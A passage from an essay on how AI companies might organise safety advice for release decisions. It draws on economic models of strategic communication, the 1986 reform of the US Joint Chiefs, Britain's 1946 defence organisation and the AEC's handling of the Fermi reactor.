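| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

The adviser loses from the vagueness too. Wolitzky points out that both people in this example prefer the more informative equilibrium. If the adviser could commit to reporting the exact risk, her loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025. A company could get some of this benefit by deciding, before anyone runs the tests, how the results will translate into a risk rating.

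The example also treats risk as a single number. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that is more hopeful for advisers whose aims differ greatly from the decision-maker's. A seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one, so the buyer should ignore any claim that both are excellent. But the seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, and in the example an honest ranking raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Similarly, a safety adviser who always wants more protection may be of little help in judging how dangerous the coding assistant is, yet still be credible on whether web browsing is a bigger danger than running commands.

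### How people behave in experiments

*Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) reviews laboratory tests of these models. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji ran the first test of Crawford and Sobel's main predictions, with four possible risks and strangers paired at random for twelve rounds. Participants conveyed more information when their interests were closer. Cai and Wang later found the same relationship with five possible states.

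Advisers in these experiments were also more honest than the theory predicts, and listeners were more trusting. Cai and Wang found this even when the two sides' interests were so far apart that messages should have carried no information. The extra honesty did not help much, and average earnings stayed close to the theoretical prediction, because listeners misinterpreted the messages. In an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, buyers frequently believed sellers' inflated claims and paid too much.

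The experiments were games with small stakes, and a safety adviser who deals with the same executives for years has a reputation to keep. Still, the results suggest that a moderate difference in aims harms an adviser's honesty less than the equations imply, and that a release authority may trust a colleague's optimism too much.

Blume and colleagues also describe an experiment by Weber and Camerer that supports the defenders of shared responsibility. It shows that being an outsider is a disadvantage even when everyone wants the same thing. Pairs of participants described office photographs to each other against the clock. After twenty rounds they had developed private shorthand, such as "PowerPoint" for a picture that had once taken several sentences to describe. The experimenters then moved a member of one group into another. Descriptions took longer, and although the merged groups improved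 over ten more rounds, they did not regain their earlier speed. Engineers on a product team have a similar shorthand for their tests and fixes, so an adviser who arrives a week before launch may misunderstand them even when they are trying to help her.

### Evidence the authority can check

Crawford and Sobel's results depend on the authority being unable to check the advice. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which an adviser can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Those models, which began with Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, lead to a much more favourable conclusion.

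Suppose everyone knows that the product team tested the assistant against 400 attacks. If the team leaves the result out of its report, the release authority should assume the worst, since a team with a good result would have shown it. A team with a mediocre result would then rather disclose it than let the authority assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to each worse result in turn, so the team would disclose any result except the very worst. The argument fails if the authority doesn't know whether the team ran the test, because the team may have had no result to report.

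An adviser also chooses which evidence to look for. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) models an adviser for whom learning takes effort, and who reports everything she learns but decides what to learn. Someone who checks only whether her report is accurate will miss that choice, as they would with the engineers' test of their filter, which was accurate but flattering.

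Some advice falls between cheap talk and hard evidence because the adviser could falsify it, but doing so would trouble her conscience or harm her career. Blume and colleagues summarise a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which such advisers inflate their reports by a predictable amount. Experienced readers correct for the inflation and recover the truth, while naive readers take the figures literally. A routine safety memo could therefore alarm a new board member more than the executives who read one every month.

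*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds that an adviser's messages may become less informative when the decision-maker has his own source of information. So a well-informed release authority may still need to worry about the quality of the advice it gets.

### Letting the adviser decide

In every row of the table of gaps, the authority does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed person unless the conflict between their aims is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the worked example, delegation remains better until the gap reaches about 0.29, by which point advice has already stopped conveying any information.

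AI companies are very uncertain about what their models can do, so on Dessein's reasoning they have an unusually strong case for letting a safety body make release decisions. But the adviser in his model is better informed about everything that matters, whereas a safety team may know much more than the chief executive about attacks and much less about what customers lose from a delay.

Dessein also finds that keeping a right to reject the delegate's choice usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. He calls this a veto right, but in a release decision it would be an override. An adviser who expects to be overridden has to consider what the authority will accept as well as what is best, and so shades its advice again. OpenAI's leaders keep a right of this kind over their Safety Advisory Group. Dessein sees some merit in delegating to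 an intermediary as a compromise.

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser whose proposals the decision-maker can all reject. She shares his aims, except that she ignores the value to him of rejecting them all. Suppose the reviewer thinks that redesigning the assistant's permissions would be safest, but a filter looks better on paper. If she recommends the redesign, the head of product may do neither and ship the assistant as it is, so she recommends the filter. Both might have been better off with the redesign.

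### Using more than one adviser

A release authority could also hear from two advisers who argue opposite sides. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why it can be cheaper to hire one person to argue for a decision and another to argue against it than to pay a neutral investigator. If a neutral investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the decision will be about the same as if she had found nothing, so an employer who can reward her only according to the decision will find it hard to pay her for that work. Each advocate has a reason to search, because each wins if the evidence favours their side.

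A product manager could argue for launching an AI system while a separate safety adviser argues against it. Neither would have to be impartial, which avoids the strain of asking one person to both support the launch and criticize it. But each would have a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, so the arrangement works best if both can see the same test results. A safety adviser whose job is to oppose every launch will also find it difficult to keep judging risks accurately.

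Theorists have also studied whether a decision-maker can get the truth by consulting two experts and comparing their reports. Blume and colleagues report that he sometimes can, in theory, if he responds to any disagreement in a way that both experts dislike. For example, the head of product might announce that he will cancel the launch whenever the two reports differ, but nobody would believe him. Battaglini showed that when the experts report a single quantity, full honesty depends on implausible beliefs of this kind. When they report several quantities, honesty need not depend on such beliefs, because each expert can report on the matters where her interests match the decision-maker's.

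An adviser's report may have two readers, such as the chief executive and the board. Farrell and Gibbons, again as Blume and colleagues describe them, compared private messages to each reader with one message that both can see. An adviser who would be honest with each reader in private can also be honest in a shared message, and sometimes she is honest only because the other reader will see it too. In other cases, she would be frank with one reader in private but not in a shared message. Even so, the comparison gives a company some reason to send the board the same report that management receives.

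### People who have to carry out the decision

In the models so far, the adviser only gives advice. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, consider an employee who has to carry out the decision and whose preferences may differ from the decision-maker's. If he thinks the project is a mistake, he puts little effort into it, which makes it more likely to fail. The decision-maker therefore has to choose projects that the evidence supports instead of the ones she likes.

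According to the 2005 working version, a certain amount of disagreement prevents some bad decisions and makes the decision-maker's orders more believable, because everyone knows she had to bring a reluctant colleague along. But it also makes that colleague less motivated. The published paper concludes that dissent can be worth this loss of motivation, particularly when information is useful and uncertainty is high.

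This supports shared responsibility, but only if the people sharing it are willing to disagree. An engineer who has to run the launch can make an executive reconsider in a way that a separate adviser cannot, because the launch would go badly without the engineer. A company that has picked its engineers for their enthusiasm about shipping does not have this check.

*Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) offers some evidence from real firms. It counts senior executives as independent of the chief executive if they joined the firm before the chief executive took office. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable and had more managerial slack. These executives all had operational jobs and reported to the chief executive, so their independence came from not having been hired by him. The result may exaggerate the benefit of independence,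 since a chief executive who takes over a failing firm often replaces its managers, and the firm would have been less profitable anyway.

In another paper, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar apply a similar model to banks, where a trader chooses an asset and a risk manager approves or refuses it. They quote a description of one central risk department as "not driven by the market", and ask when this arrangement might fail. One limit of the set-up is that a risk manager who can only approve or refuse never sees the safer options that the trader did not propose.

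### What the product team tells the adviser

A separate adviser has to learn about the system from people who may not want to help her. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled the equivalent problem for company boards in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he tells the directors more, he gets better advice, but they also become better able to interfere with his plans. More independent directors are more inclined to interfere, so he tells them less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is somewhat friendly to management.

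A safety adviser has the same difficulty with engineers who want to launch. If she can delay their work, they have a reason not to tell her about a fix that half of them think is fragile. Separation may widen the difference between her aims and the engineers', which is the difference that matters here.

This weakens the case for delegation. Suppose the engineers want 0.20 less protection than the release authority, while the adviser wants 0.05 more. If the authority lets the adviser decide, the gap between the engineers and the person deciding grows from 0.20 to 0.25. He could have learned a little from the engineers' unverifiable remarks, but she can learn nothing from them. In Crawford and Sobel's example, the adviser already knew the risk, so the authority lost almost nothing by delegating. An adviser who depends on the engineers for information may know much less once she has power over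 them. She can avoid some of this loss if she can read the logs and run her own tests.

### Which kinds of accountability help

Defenders of shared responsibility argue that an adviser should have to answer for the result. Psychologists have run many experiments on accountability, typically by telling some participants they will have to justify their judgements to someone and leaving others anonymous. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these studies in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability can make people think harder, make no difference or make their judgement worse.

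Participants were most self-critical when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and was more interested in how they reached their judgement than in the outcome. When participants knew what the audience thought, they tended to adopt its opinion, much as Prendergast's workers do. When they learned about the audience only after committing to an opinion, they put their effort into defending it. Accountability made some mistakes more common, such as giving weight to irrelevant details.

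A safety adviser on a product team usually works under conditions unfavourable to good advice. She knows that the head of product wants to launch, she may have approved earlier versions, and people will judge her by whether the launch succeeds. A separate adviser can avoid these conditions, but not if she reports to a safety director whose opinions are just as well known.

The review also complicates the use of Brier scores, which are based on outcomes. A company that punishes an adviser for a single bad forecast will probably make her defensive. It would fit the experimental findings better to score many forecasts and to question her about her reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. Most participants in the experiments were students making judgements of little consequence, so it is uncertain how strongly these effects apply to experienced professionals.

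### Whose aims count?

If these models are roughly right, an adviser whom the release authority appraises will probably drift towards the authority's known opinion, especially when she has little hard evidence. A separate adviser who favours caution will probably be believable when she clears a model, but her objections will be harder to interpret. Engineers are also likely to tell her less as her power over them grows. Nobody has measured the gap between the adviser's aims and the release authority's at an AI company, but a company could do so by giving both the same complete evidence on past releases and comparing the protections each would have chosen.

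All the losses in Crawford and Sobel's example are losses to the release authority. The 0.05 counts as the adviser's bias only because the calculation takes the release authority's preferences as correct. If the company wants less caution than the public would, the adviser's "bias" may be what the public would want.

Suppose the public shares the adviser's preference for 0.05 more protection. If she decides, the public loses nothing. If she only advises, the public loses about 0.018, because her messages are vague and the authority then chooses too little protection on average. An adviser loyal to the authority could report the exact risk, and the public would lose only 0.0025. So even someone who cares only about the public should prefer the loyal adviser, as long as the authority keeps the decision. An adviser who shares the public's preference is the better choice once she can decide,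 and her power to decide matters more when the authority's aims are further from the public's.

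## What does the separation of military advice from command show?

For almost forty years after 1947, most of the American president's senior military advisers also ran the services whose forces and budgets they advised him about. In 1986 Congress gave the leading advisory role to an officer who neither ran a service nor commanded forces. Britain had faced a similar choice in 1946 and preferred the opposite principle, that the people who make a plan should have to carry it out.

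### Two jobs for each chief

The United States formed the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Second World War, when it needed a committee to match Britain's Chiefs of Staff. By the early 1980s the members were a chairman, who ran no service, and the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Each service head had two jobs, an arrangement known as "dual-hatting". He trained and equipped his own service and fought for its budget, and he also joined the other members in advising the president and the secretary of defense on what was best for the armed forces as a whole.

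The chairman could do little to settle their differences. The system set up in 1947 gave him limited powers and required unanimity for all but the most routine decisions, according to Congress's *Background Material on Structural Reform of the Department of Defense*.

*Reforming the Joint Military Establishment* (McKitrick, 1985) collects complaints from people who had received the committee's advice or helped to write it. Lawrence Korb, an assistant secretary of defense, said the chiefs took two years to answer a question about how many troops the United States should keep in Europe, and then answered vaguely. James Ambrose, the under secretary of the Army, noted that they had recommended the same number of Army divisions for 25 years, however the threat changed. Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, found the chiefs' individual advice "very wise, very thoughtful", but thought their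 joint papers on contentious subjects were useless or worse.

Brown's contrast suggests that the problem was the arrangement, not the officers. A chief who opposed another service's programme could expect opposition to his own, so each had a reason to support the others. The chiefs also wanted to be unanimous because a united committee was harder to ignore. But they often reached agreement by leaving out whatever was controversial. Secretaries of defense then paid less attention to the resulting advice, which gave the chiefs even more reason to seek unanimity.

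The members were also short of time. McKitrick reports that between 1976 and 1981 all of them were present at only 24% of meetings, and two or more were missing from 40%. The officers who drafted the joint papers still depended on their own services for promotion. Vice Admiral Thor Hanson, who directed the Joint Staff for two years, testified that none of its Navy commanders or lieutenant commanders won early promotion in that time.

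Admiral James Holloway, a former head of the Navy, defended the system. He replied that officials call advice bad when it isn't the answer they wanted, then look for an expert who will give them that answer. He also thought dual-hatting was an advantage because the service heads knew best which units were ready to fight. General John Vessey, who became chairman in 1982, gave an example of a chief who kept his two jobs apart. Admiral James Watkins approved a Navy programme as head of the Navy, then declined to support it as a member of the Joint Chiefs after Vessey explained his objections. McKitrick accepts that good personal relationships can overcome the conflict of interest, but says these take time to develop.

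He also admits that the case against the chiefs was mostly anecdotal. Nobody had systematically studied the quality of their advice, and Ambrose remarked that only a war would show for certain whether the system worked. Even Korb's two-year wait has another explanation. The chiefs may have feared that any number they gave would become a ceiling on troops, and hoped the question would go away.

### The proposals of Jones and Meyer

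General David Jones called for reform in 1982, during his last months as chairman. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Joint Chiefs' costly bauble* suggested that he had waited because an earlier campaign would have ruined his effectiveness on everything else. If that is right, even the country's highest-ranking officer could criticise the system freely only when he was about to leave.

Jones wanted the chairman, not the committee, to be the principal military adviser. His plan would give the chairman more control over the Joint Staff, reduce the service staffs' influence on joint papers, and keep the service heads on the committee. In Air Force Magazine's *The System Will Change* (1982), Jones complained that the services spent too much time on "an intramural scramble for resources" and too little on making sure they could fight. He expected reform to come eventually, calmly or during a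 crisis.

A single adviser can answer faster than a committee, but his advice may be worse if nobody hears the views he left out. McKitrick thought the plan would make advice faster but was unsure whether the advice would be better. He also warned that an officer who held both the advisory role and command of all the forces could become a rival to the secretary of defense.

General Edward Meyer, the head of the Army, went further and blamed dual-hatting itself. He proposed replacing the Joint Chiefs with a council of senior officers from every service, none of whom would have a service to run. The council's recommendations would bind the services once the secretary of defense approved them. Its members would know the armed forces from long careers in them but would have no budget to protect. The Joint Chiefs had relied on a small panel of this kind, the Joint Strategic Survey Committee, during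 the Second World War, though its influence declined afterwards.

Critics told reformers of McKitrick's generation that such a council would sit in an "ivory tower". They said its members would lose touch with the daily condition of the forces and might lack the standing to get information from the people who had it. A safety adviser would face the same problem if product engineers told her less once she could delay them. Critics also objected that if one group planned and another carried out the plan, nobody could say who was to blame when it failed.

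McKitrick answered that the council could keep in regular contact with the service heads and field commanders. He added that the existing system had already separated planning from execution, because regional commanders, not the service heads, directed operations. General P. X. Kelley, the head of the Marine Corps, testified in congressional hearings on the Beirut bombing that the service chiefs were outside the operational chain of command. On that view, they were not responsible for operational failures.

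A Senate study revived Meyer's idea in 1985. It proposed a council of officers on their final tours of duty, whose military services could no longer do much to help or hurt their careers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Joint Chiefs Chairman Endorses Pentagon Overhaul*. Jones saw some advantages in the plan but said, "I wouldn't go that far." Senator John Warner, a former Navy secretary, predicted that the council's Navy member would clash with the head of the Navy (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

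Huntington (1984), in *Defense organization and military strategy*, found that almost everyone in the debate thought the existing defence organisation inadequate, apart from Navy admirals and Marine generals. Those officers may have been protecting their services, or they may have seen a danger that the others missed, and the agreement among the others doesn't show which.

### What Congress changed in 1986

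According to the DoD Inspector General, the House of Representatives passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 by 383 votes to 27, and the Senate passed it by 95 to 0. Its first stated purpose, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (1986), was to strengthen the position of the chairman. Congress therefore followed Jones more closely than Meyer. The service heads kept both jobs, but the chairman became the principal military adviser. Orders now run from the president through the secretary of defense to the commanders in the field, bypassing the service heads.

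The U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2023) sets out the current rules. The chairman outranks every other officer but "may not exercise military command". He must consult the other chiefs and the field commanders as necessary. If another chief submits an opinion that differs from his, he must present it to the president or secretary of defense at the same time as his own, but he must also ensure that dissent doesn't unduly delay his advice.

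This protects a chief who states his disagreement, but not one who keeps quiet for the sake of harmony. The chairman is also supposed to report the range of military opinion, but only "as he considers appropriate". A chief who distrusts the chairman's summary would be wise to write his own summary.

Members of the Joint Chiefs may also make recommendations to Congress if they tell the secretary of defense first. Since a 2016 amendment, they can advise the president on their own initiative after telling both the secretary and the chairman. Advance notice prevents surprises, but it also gives a superior time to talk the adviser out of giving the advice. The same amendment removed the chiefs' duty to advise the president when asked.

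Congress has given the chairman a second written duty that resembles a company's risk report. Every year he assesses the risks in the national military strategy, in time for the document to go to Congress. He has to define "significant" risk and identify the risks that come from the strategy's assumptions. An AI safety adviser who did this would have to explain, for example, how much her clearance of the coding assistant depended on the password filter working as well in use as it had in testing.

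The chairman has some ties to both operations and the president. By law he must already have been vice chairman, a service head or a commander of one of the major combatant commands, unless the president waives the requirement. He has therefore shared responsibility for operations or forces before becoming an adviser, which partly answers the worry that he would be out of touch with them. His term is four years, but the president, whom he advises, can dismiss him before it ends.

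### What later assessments found

Ten years after the Act, about 400 people attended a symposium at the National Defense University on its effects. One admirer called the Act probably the greatest sea change in the American military since 1775. Such praise was to be expected, because the speakers included Jones and others who had campaigned for the reform.

Jim Thomas of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, gave a more mixed account in his Senate testimony (CSBA, 2015). He credited the Act with strengthening the chairman and improving the quality of the officers on the Joint Staff. That is a real gain if Hanson was right that joint work had been bad for a career. But Thomas thought the country still lacked a central military body with the authority to set priorities across regions and direct forces accordingly, an authority that better advice alone would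 not supply.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols* (2011), the chairman and the field commanders became the dominant officers after the Goldwater-Nichols Act, and the services lost much of their influence. An article in War on the Rocks credits the Act with making the services fight together more effectively, but suggests that it blurred the roles of the chairman and the secretary of defense. The chairman has to advise both the secretary, who is his immediate superior, and the president, who is the secretary's boss, even when the two disagree. A safety adviser who answers to the head of product and also briefs the chief executive would be in a similar position.

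Others thought Congress had not fixed the original problem. Chiarelli argued that as long as the service heads had two jobs, people would treat even good joint advice from them on budgets as the least that everyone could agree on. He wanted to replace them with a council like Meyer's that would also include civilians. Isenberg (1988), in *Missing the Point*, doubted that the reforms would improve American defence policy at all.

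These assessments are stronger evidence that the Act improved the services' ability to fight together than that it improved advice. Congress changed the chain of command, officers' careers and the advisory system all at once, so it is hard to attribute later successes to the new adviser. The assessors also did not compare the accuracy of the chiefs' predictions before and after 1986, as one could with Brier scores.

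### The British case for planners who carry out the plan

In October 1946 Clement Attlee's government asked Parliament to approve its White Paper *Central Organisation for Defence*. In the Commons debate, recorded in Hansard as *Defence Central Organisation*, Attlee called for an "intimate connection" between planners and those who would have to carry out their plans. Later in the speech he went further on civil defence, where the departments responsible for carrying out the plans were also to prepare them.

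Oliver Lyttelton, replying for the opposition, said that Winston Churchill had held firmly to the same principle during the war, when the Chiefs of Staff agreed a plan and then set in motion the forces that would execute it. Lyttelton was glad that paragraph 16 of the White Paper blamed many of the failures in Germany's direction of the war on the lack of this practice. In the House of Lords, Lord Chatfield agreed with the paper's objections to a combined general staff that would plan for all three services, arguing that "You must have the same people responsible for both" (Hansard, *Defence Organization*).

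There was little dissent. When the Commons debate resumed, Brigadier Head, also from the opposition, said his party would probably have produced much the same document, according to Hansard.

Attlee also explained why an earlier separate coordinating role had failed. Before the war, Britain had appointed a minister to coordinate defence but left the service ministers' powers unchanged. "His scope was too wide, and his authority too small", Attlee said. Chatfield had held that post himself. A company that appoints a chief safety officer but leaves every product head's powers unchanged would risk the same failure.

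Lyttelton gave an example of why shared responsibility might sharpen judgement. Admiral Sir Bruce Fraser was responsible for designing the Navy's ships, and later commanded fleets that included them in war. Someone who may have to sail in a ship has a reason to ask whether it is safe.

But Lyttelton valued the wartime system because it let ministers hear a purely military view of what was desirable and possible before they discussed money. He thought the new Defence Committee had too many economic ministers, and he feared that its decisions would become compromises. For an AI company, his position would mean that the people who run a system should assess its dangers, and nobody should bring up the revenue forecast until they finish.

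The comparison with Germany is weaker than the principle it was used to support. At the Nuremberg trials in January 1946, the prosecution said that senior German staff officers had made general plans together with the field commanders who would carry them out, according to the transcript published by PHDN. The prosecutors had a reason to stress how closely the generals had worked together, because they wanted the court to declare the German high command a criminal organisation. But if they were even partly right, the Germans had not separated planners from commanders as completely as the British believed.

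A chart described in PHDN (1946) shows that Germany also had one high command for the armed forces as a whole and another for each of the three services. Rivalry among these four headquarters could have caused many of the same failures. Germany also lost the war for reasons unrelated to its command structure. Lyttelton reminded the House that it was discussing the White Paper "against the background of victory", which made it easy to give the British system too much credit.

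### Which responsibility does the adviser share?

The British chiefs of 1946 each had two jobs, an arrangement Chatfield approved of. The American chiefs whom reformers condemned in 1982 also had two jobs each, but the two systems differed in who directed the forces once everyone had agreed on a plan.

| Arrangement | Main military adviser | Adviser's other work | Who directs operations |
|---|---|---|---|
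| Britain, 1946 | Chiefs of Staff together | Each runs a service | The chiefs set the forces in motion |
| United States before 1986 | Joint Chiefs as a committee | All but the chairman run a service | Regional commanders |
| Meyer's proposal | Council of senior officers | None | Regional commanders |
| United States since 1986 | Chairman | Runs no service, commands no forces | Combatant commanders |

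By the 1980s an American service head shared responsibility for his service's budget but, as Kelley told Congress, not for the operation. He therefore had the conflict of interest that comes with shared responsibility, but much less of the benefit the British claimed for it. So the American experience does not refute the British principle, but nor can that principle be used to justify the old Joint Chiefs.

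The kind of responsibility an adviser shares therefore matters at an AI company. The engineer who will be woken at night if the coding assistant leaks passwords resembles a British chief, because she has to deal with the consequences of the plan. A manager whose budget grows if the assistant launches on Thursday resembles an American service head before 1986. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could include both kinds of people.

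### How presidents used military advice

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts examined American decisions about the use of force after the Second World War. He found that generals and admirals were not consistently more eager than civilian officials to go to war. The two groups differed more once the country had decided to fight, and the officers then tended to want more force, used more quickly. Military advisers had the most influence when they argued against using force.

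Crawford and Sobel's model would predict that last pattern. If a president believes that generals usually favour force, he learns more from a general who opposes it. He also takes a political risk if he overrules that general and the operation fails. Safety advisers at AI companies will usually have a reputation for favouring caution, so their warnings would not gain this extra credibility. They might still make an executive hesitate, provided someone outside the company could later find out that he had been warned.

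H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) describes how military advice failed as the United States entered the Vietnam War. President Lyndon Johnson wanted his advisers to agree and did not want a public argument about the war before the 1964 election. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were divided by service over what to do, which made it easier for Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to exclude them from the important decisions. McMaster holds Johnson and his civilian advisers chiefly responsible, but he also blames the chiefs for failing to make their doubts clear, including to Congress.

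McMaster's account supports the critics of dual-hatting, since advisers without services to defend might have found it easier to agree on a strategy. But it also suggests that separating advisers from the services doesn't make them independent of the president. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman until the middle of 1964, had no service to run and was close to the administration. The other chiefs' advice went through him, so he could filter it, and McMaster describes him as helping McNamara by playing down their objections. The 1986 requirement to present written dissent alongside the chairman's advice directly addresses the danger of such filtering.

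### How far apart should adviser and leader stand?

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that politicians should decide the aims, and that professional officers should have independence in military matters, stay out of politics and obey. On this view, an AI company's executives would let the safety staff choose the tests and estimate the risk, and the safety staff would accept the executives' decision on the release.

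Eliot Cohen disagreed in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied the wartime leaders Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, and found that they questioned their generals relentlessly, even on technical details. He called the relationship an "unequal dialogue", because both sides spoke bluntly but only the politician had the final word. A chief executive who followed Cohen would ask which attacks the engineers had used to tune the filter. He would also need to ask without revealing the answer he hoped for, or he would turn his adviser into one of Prendergast's "yes men".

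Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats military officers as agents who may or may not do what their civilian principals want. An officer who dislikes a proposal can exaggerate its cost, delay it or leak it, and civilians decide how closely to watch for this and whether to punish it. Feaver insists that elected leaders have a "right to be wrong", so an adviser should warn them honestly and then let them make the mistake.

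Jones described his own conduct in similar terms. He told Air Force Magazine that President Jimmy Carter gave the military a full hearing on the B-1 bomber in 1977 and then ruled against it. The Air Force's leaders, he said, considered it improper to try to overturn the decision. When Congress asked for his professional opinion on the MX missile, he gave it even though it differed from the administration's. He thought an adviser could answer such questions honestly without campaigning against the president.

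### From generals to AI safety advisers

Some of these ideas apply easily outside the military, and Jones also published his case in *Directors & Boards*, a magazine for company directors. But applying the military reformers' lessons to AI companies is an inference, and it is stronger on some points than on others.

The biggest difference is whom the decision-maker answers to. A president's right to be wrong rests on an election in which many of the people who will bear the consequences can vote. The head of an AI company answers to a board and, usually, to shareholders, but many of the people a dangerous system could harm are neither customers nor investors. The case for deferring to the decision-maker after an honest warning is therefore weaker at a company. That doesn't justify a safety adviser in exaggerating, since that would make her next warning less believable, whoever was in charge.

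Service interest is also an imperfect analogy for the profit motive. The Army, Navy and Air Force competed for the same money, so an officer from one had a reason to find fault with another's plans, though the chiefs often traded support instead. An investigator could at least infer from the old Joint Chiefs' vague papers that somebody had disagreed. At an AI company, the heads of research, product and sales may all benefit from the same launch, so a committee of them could agree sincerely and quickly, with no bargaining for an investigator to discover.

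Military chiefs and AI safety advisers also differ in where they can take their dissent. An American chief can take his recommendations to Congress, which votes on the defence budget, holds public hearings and does not work for the secretary of defense. An adviser's access to her company's board is only a partial substitute, because directors are responsible for the company's success. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is somewhat closer to what Congress provides, although most of its members have also been directors of the company. A regulator is more independent than either, but it may know less about the system and have no power to act before launch.

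Military advisers may also find it easier to speak up because an officer on his final tour has a high rank, a pension and few promotions left to lose. A safety adviser in the middle of her career may hold shares in the company and need a reference from it. But she can move to a competitor, whereas a general cannot take a job with another country's army. The Senate's idea of using people on their last posting might suit a company with engineers close to retirement, but AI companies are young and may not have many.

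The 1986 Act does not give the chairman a veto. The president and the secretary of defense can reject his advice and proceed, so the American experience provides little evidence of what would happen if a safety adviser had the power to stop a release.

AI companies can test their advisers more often than the Pentagon can. Ambrose thought that only a war could test the Joint Chiefs, and wars are rare and hard to compare. A large AI company releases several systems a year, and outsiders usually start attacking the safeguards within hours. If the company kept dated records of its advisers' forecasts, it could compare advisers who are separate from the release decision with advisers who share responsibility for it, using the same releases. Nobody managed to make this comparison for the chiefs in forty years of argument.

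## What happened where other industries separated safety review from operations?

Investigators in nuclear power, spaceflight, medicine and military aviation have read the files and questioned the people who gave and received safety advice, whereas nobody scored the Joint Chiefs' forecasts. The investigators' findings overrepresent failures, because a review that prevents an accident leaves little to investigate. They also knew the outcome of each case, which can make a warning look clearer than it did at the time.

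### The doubts about the Fermi reactor

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which oversaw American nuclear power until 1975, had to promote the industry as well as protect the public from it. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts, assessed the hazards of each proposed reactor and left the decision to the commissioners.

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce at least as much fuel as it consumes. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. A much smaller experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test two months earlier.

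*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan, 1997), an official history of early nuclear regulation, follows the application through the AEC's records. On 6 June the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The committee could not say whether researchers would finish the necessary experiments before the company wanted to start operating. It asked for a larger research programme, and its most cautious members wanted a full-scale prototype at a remote site.

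The letter meets some of the tests of disciplined advice. The members put their view in writing before the decision and described the experiments that could change that view. But commissioners could not tell from the letter how widely the members disagreed. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on the project, told AEC staff that the letter was a compromise. He was about 95% confident that the experiments would provide the assurance the committee wanted, while some members were only 50% confident.

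Brooks thought the committee should take the most conservative view of the hazard, and that the commissioners, "fully aware of what the risks are", should then decide what chance of an accident the national programme justified. This makes it clear who decides, but a committee that always leans towards caution will have trouble making its most serious warnings stand out, which is the problem Crawford and Sobel described.

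The AEC's licensing staff accepted the committee's list of unsolved problems but were more hopeful about solving them. They recommended a conditional permit, which would let the company start building but require a second approval to operate. The commissioners agreed by three votes to one on 1 August. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily allow construction until an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but argued that waiting might delay "a very important program".

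It is hard to say whether the AEC overrode its committee. At the meeting, commissioner Thomas Murray asked the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, whether its views had changed. McCullough said they had not, and Murray voted against the permit. Yet a week later McCullough told his own members that the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it had made the project conditional on further experiments. He called the result "temporarily a happy solution". A conditional approval can satisfy both advisers and managers, but it also lets a company spend money on the project, which may make it harder for officials to refuse later.

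The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already made the decision look settled. On 28 June he told a congressional subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. Part of his job was promoting nuclear power, and he wanted to show that private industry was making progress. But he was also one of the people who had yet to decide whether the company could build.

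### A public committee and a divided agency

Murray read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee the next day, to support a request for more research money. The AEC then refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan. It sent a copy to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy but asked the members to keep it "administratively confidential", and they sent it back. AEC officials feared that experts would write less candidly if outsiders could read their reports. The AEC released the letter in October, after three unions challenged the permit. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961.

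Senator Clinton Anderson, who had led the Joint Committee during the dispute, used a 1957 law on nuclear insurance to change the procedure. The law gave the safeguards committee a statutory basis, required it to review every power reactor and made its reports public. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), a formal letter to Strauss about a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, is an early example of the committee's reports.

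Representative Chet Holifield wanted to go further and forbid the AEC to license any reactor the committee had reported against, but the House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment. The committee gained a secure position and could make its views public, but the commissioners could still override it if they did so openly.

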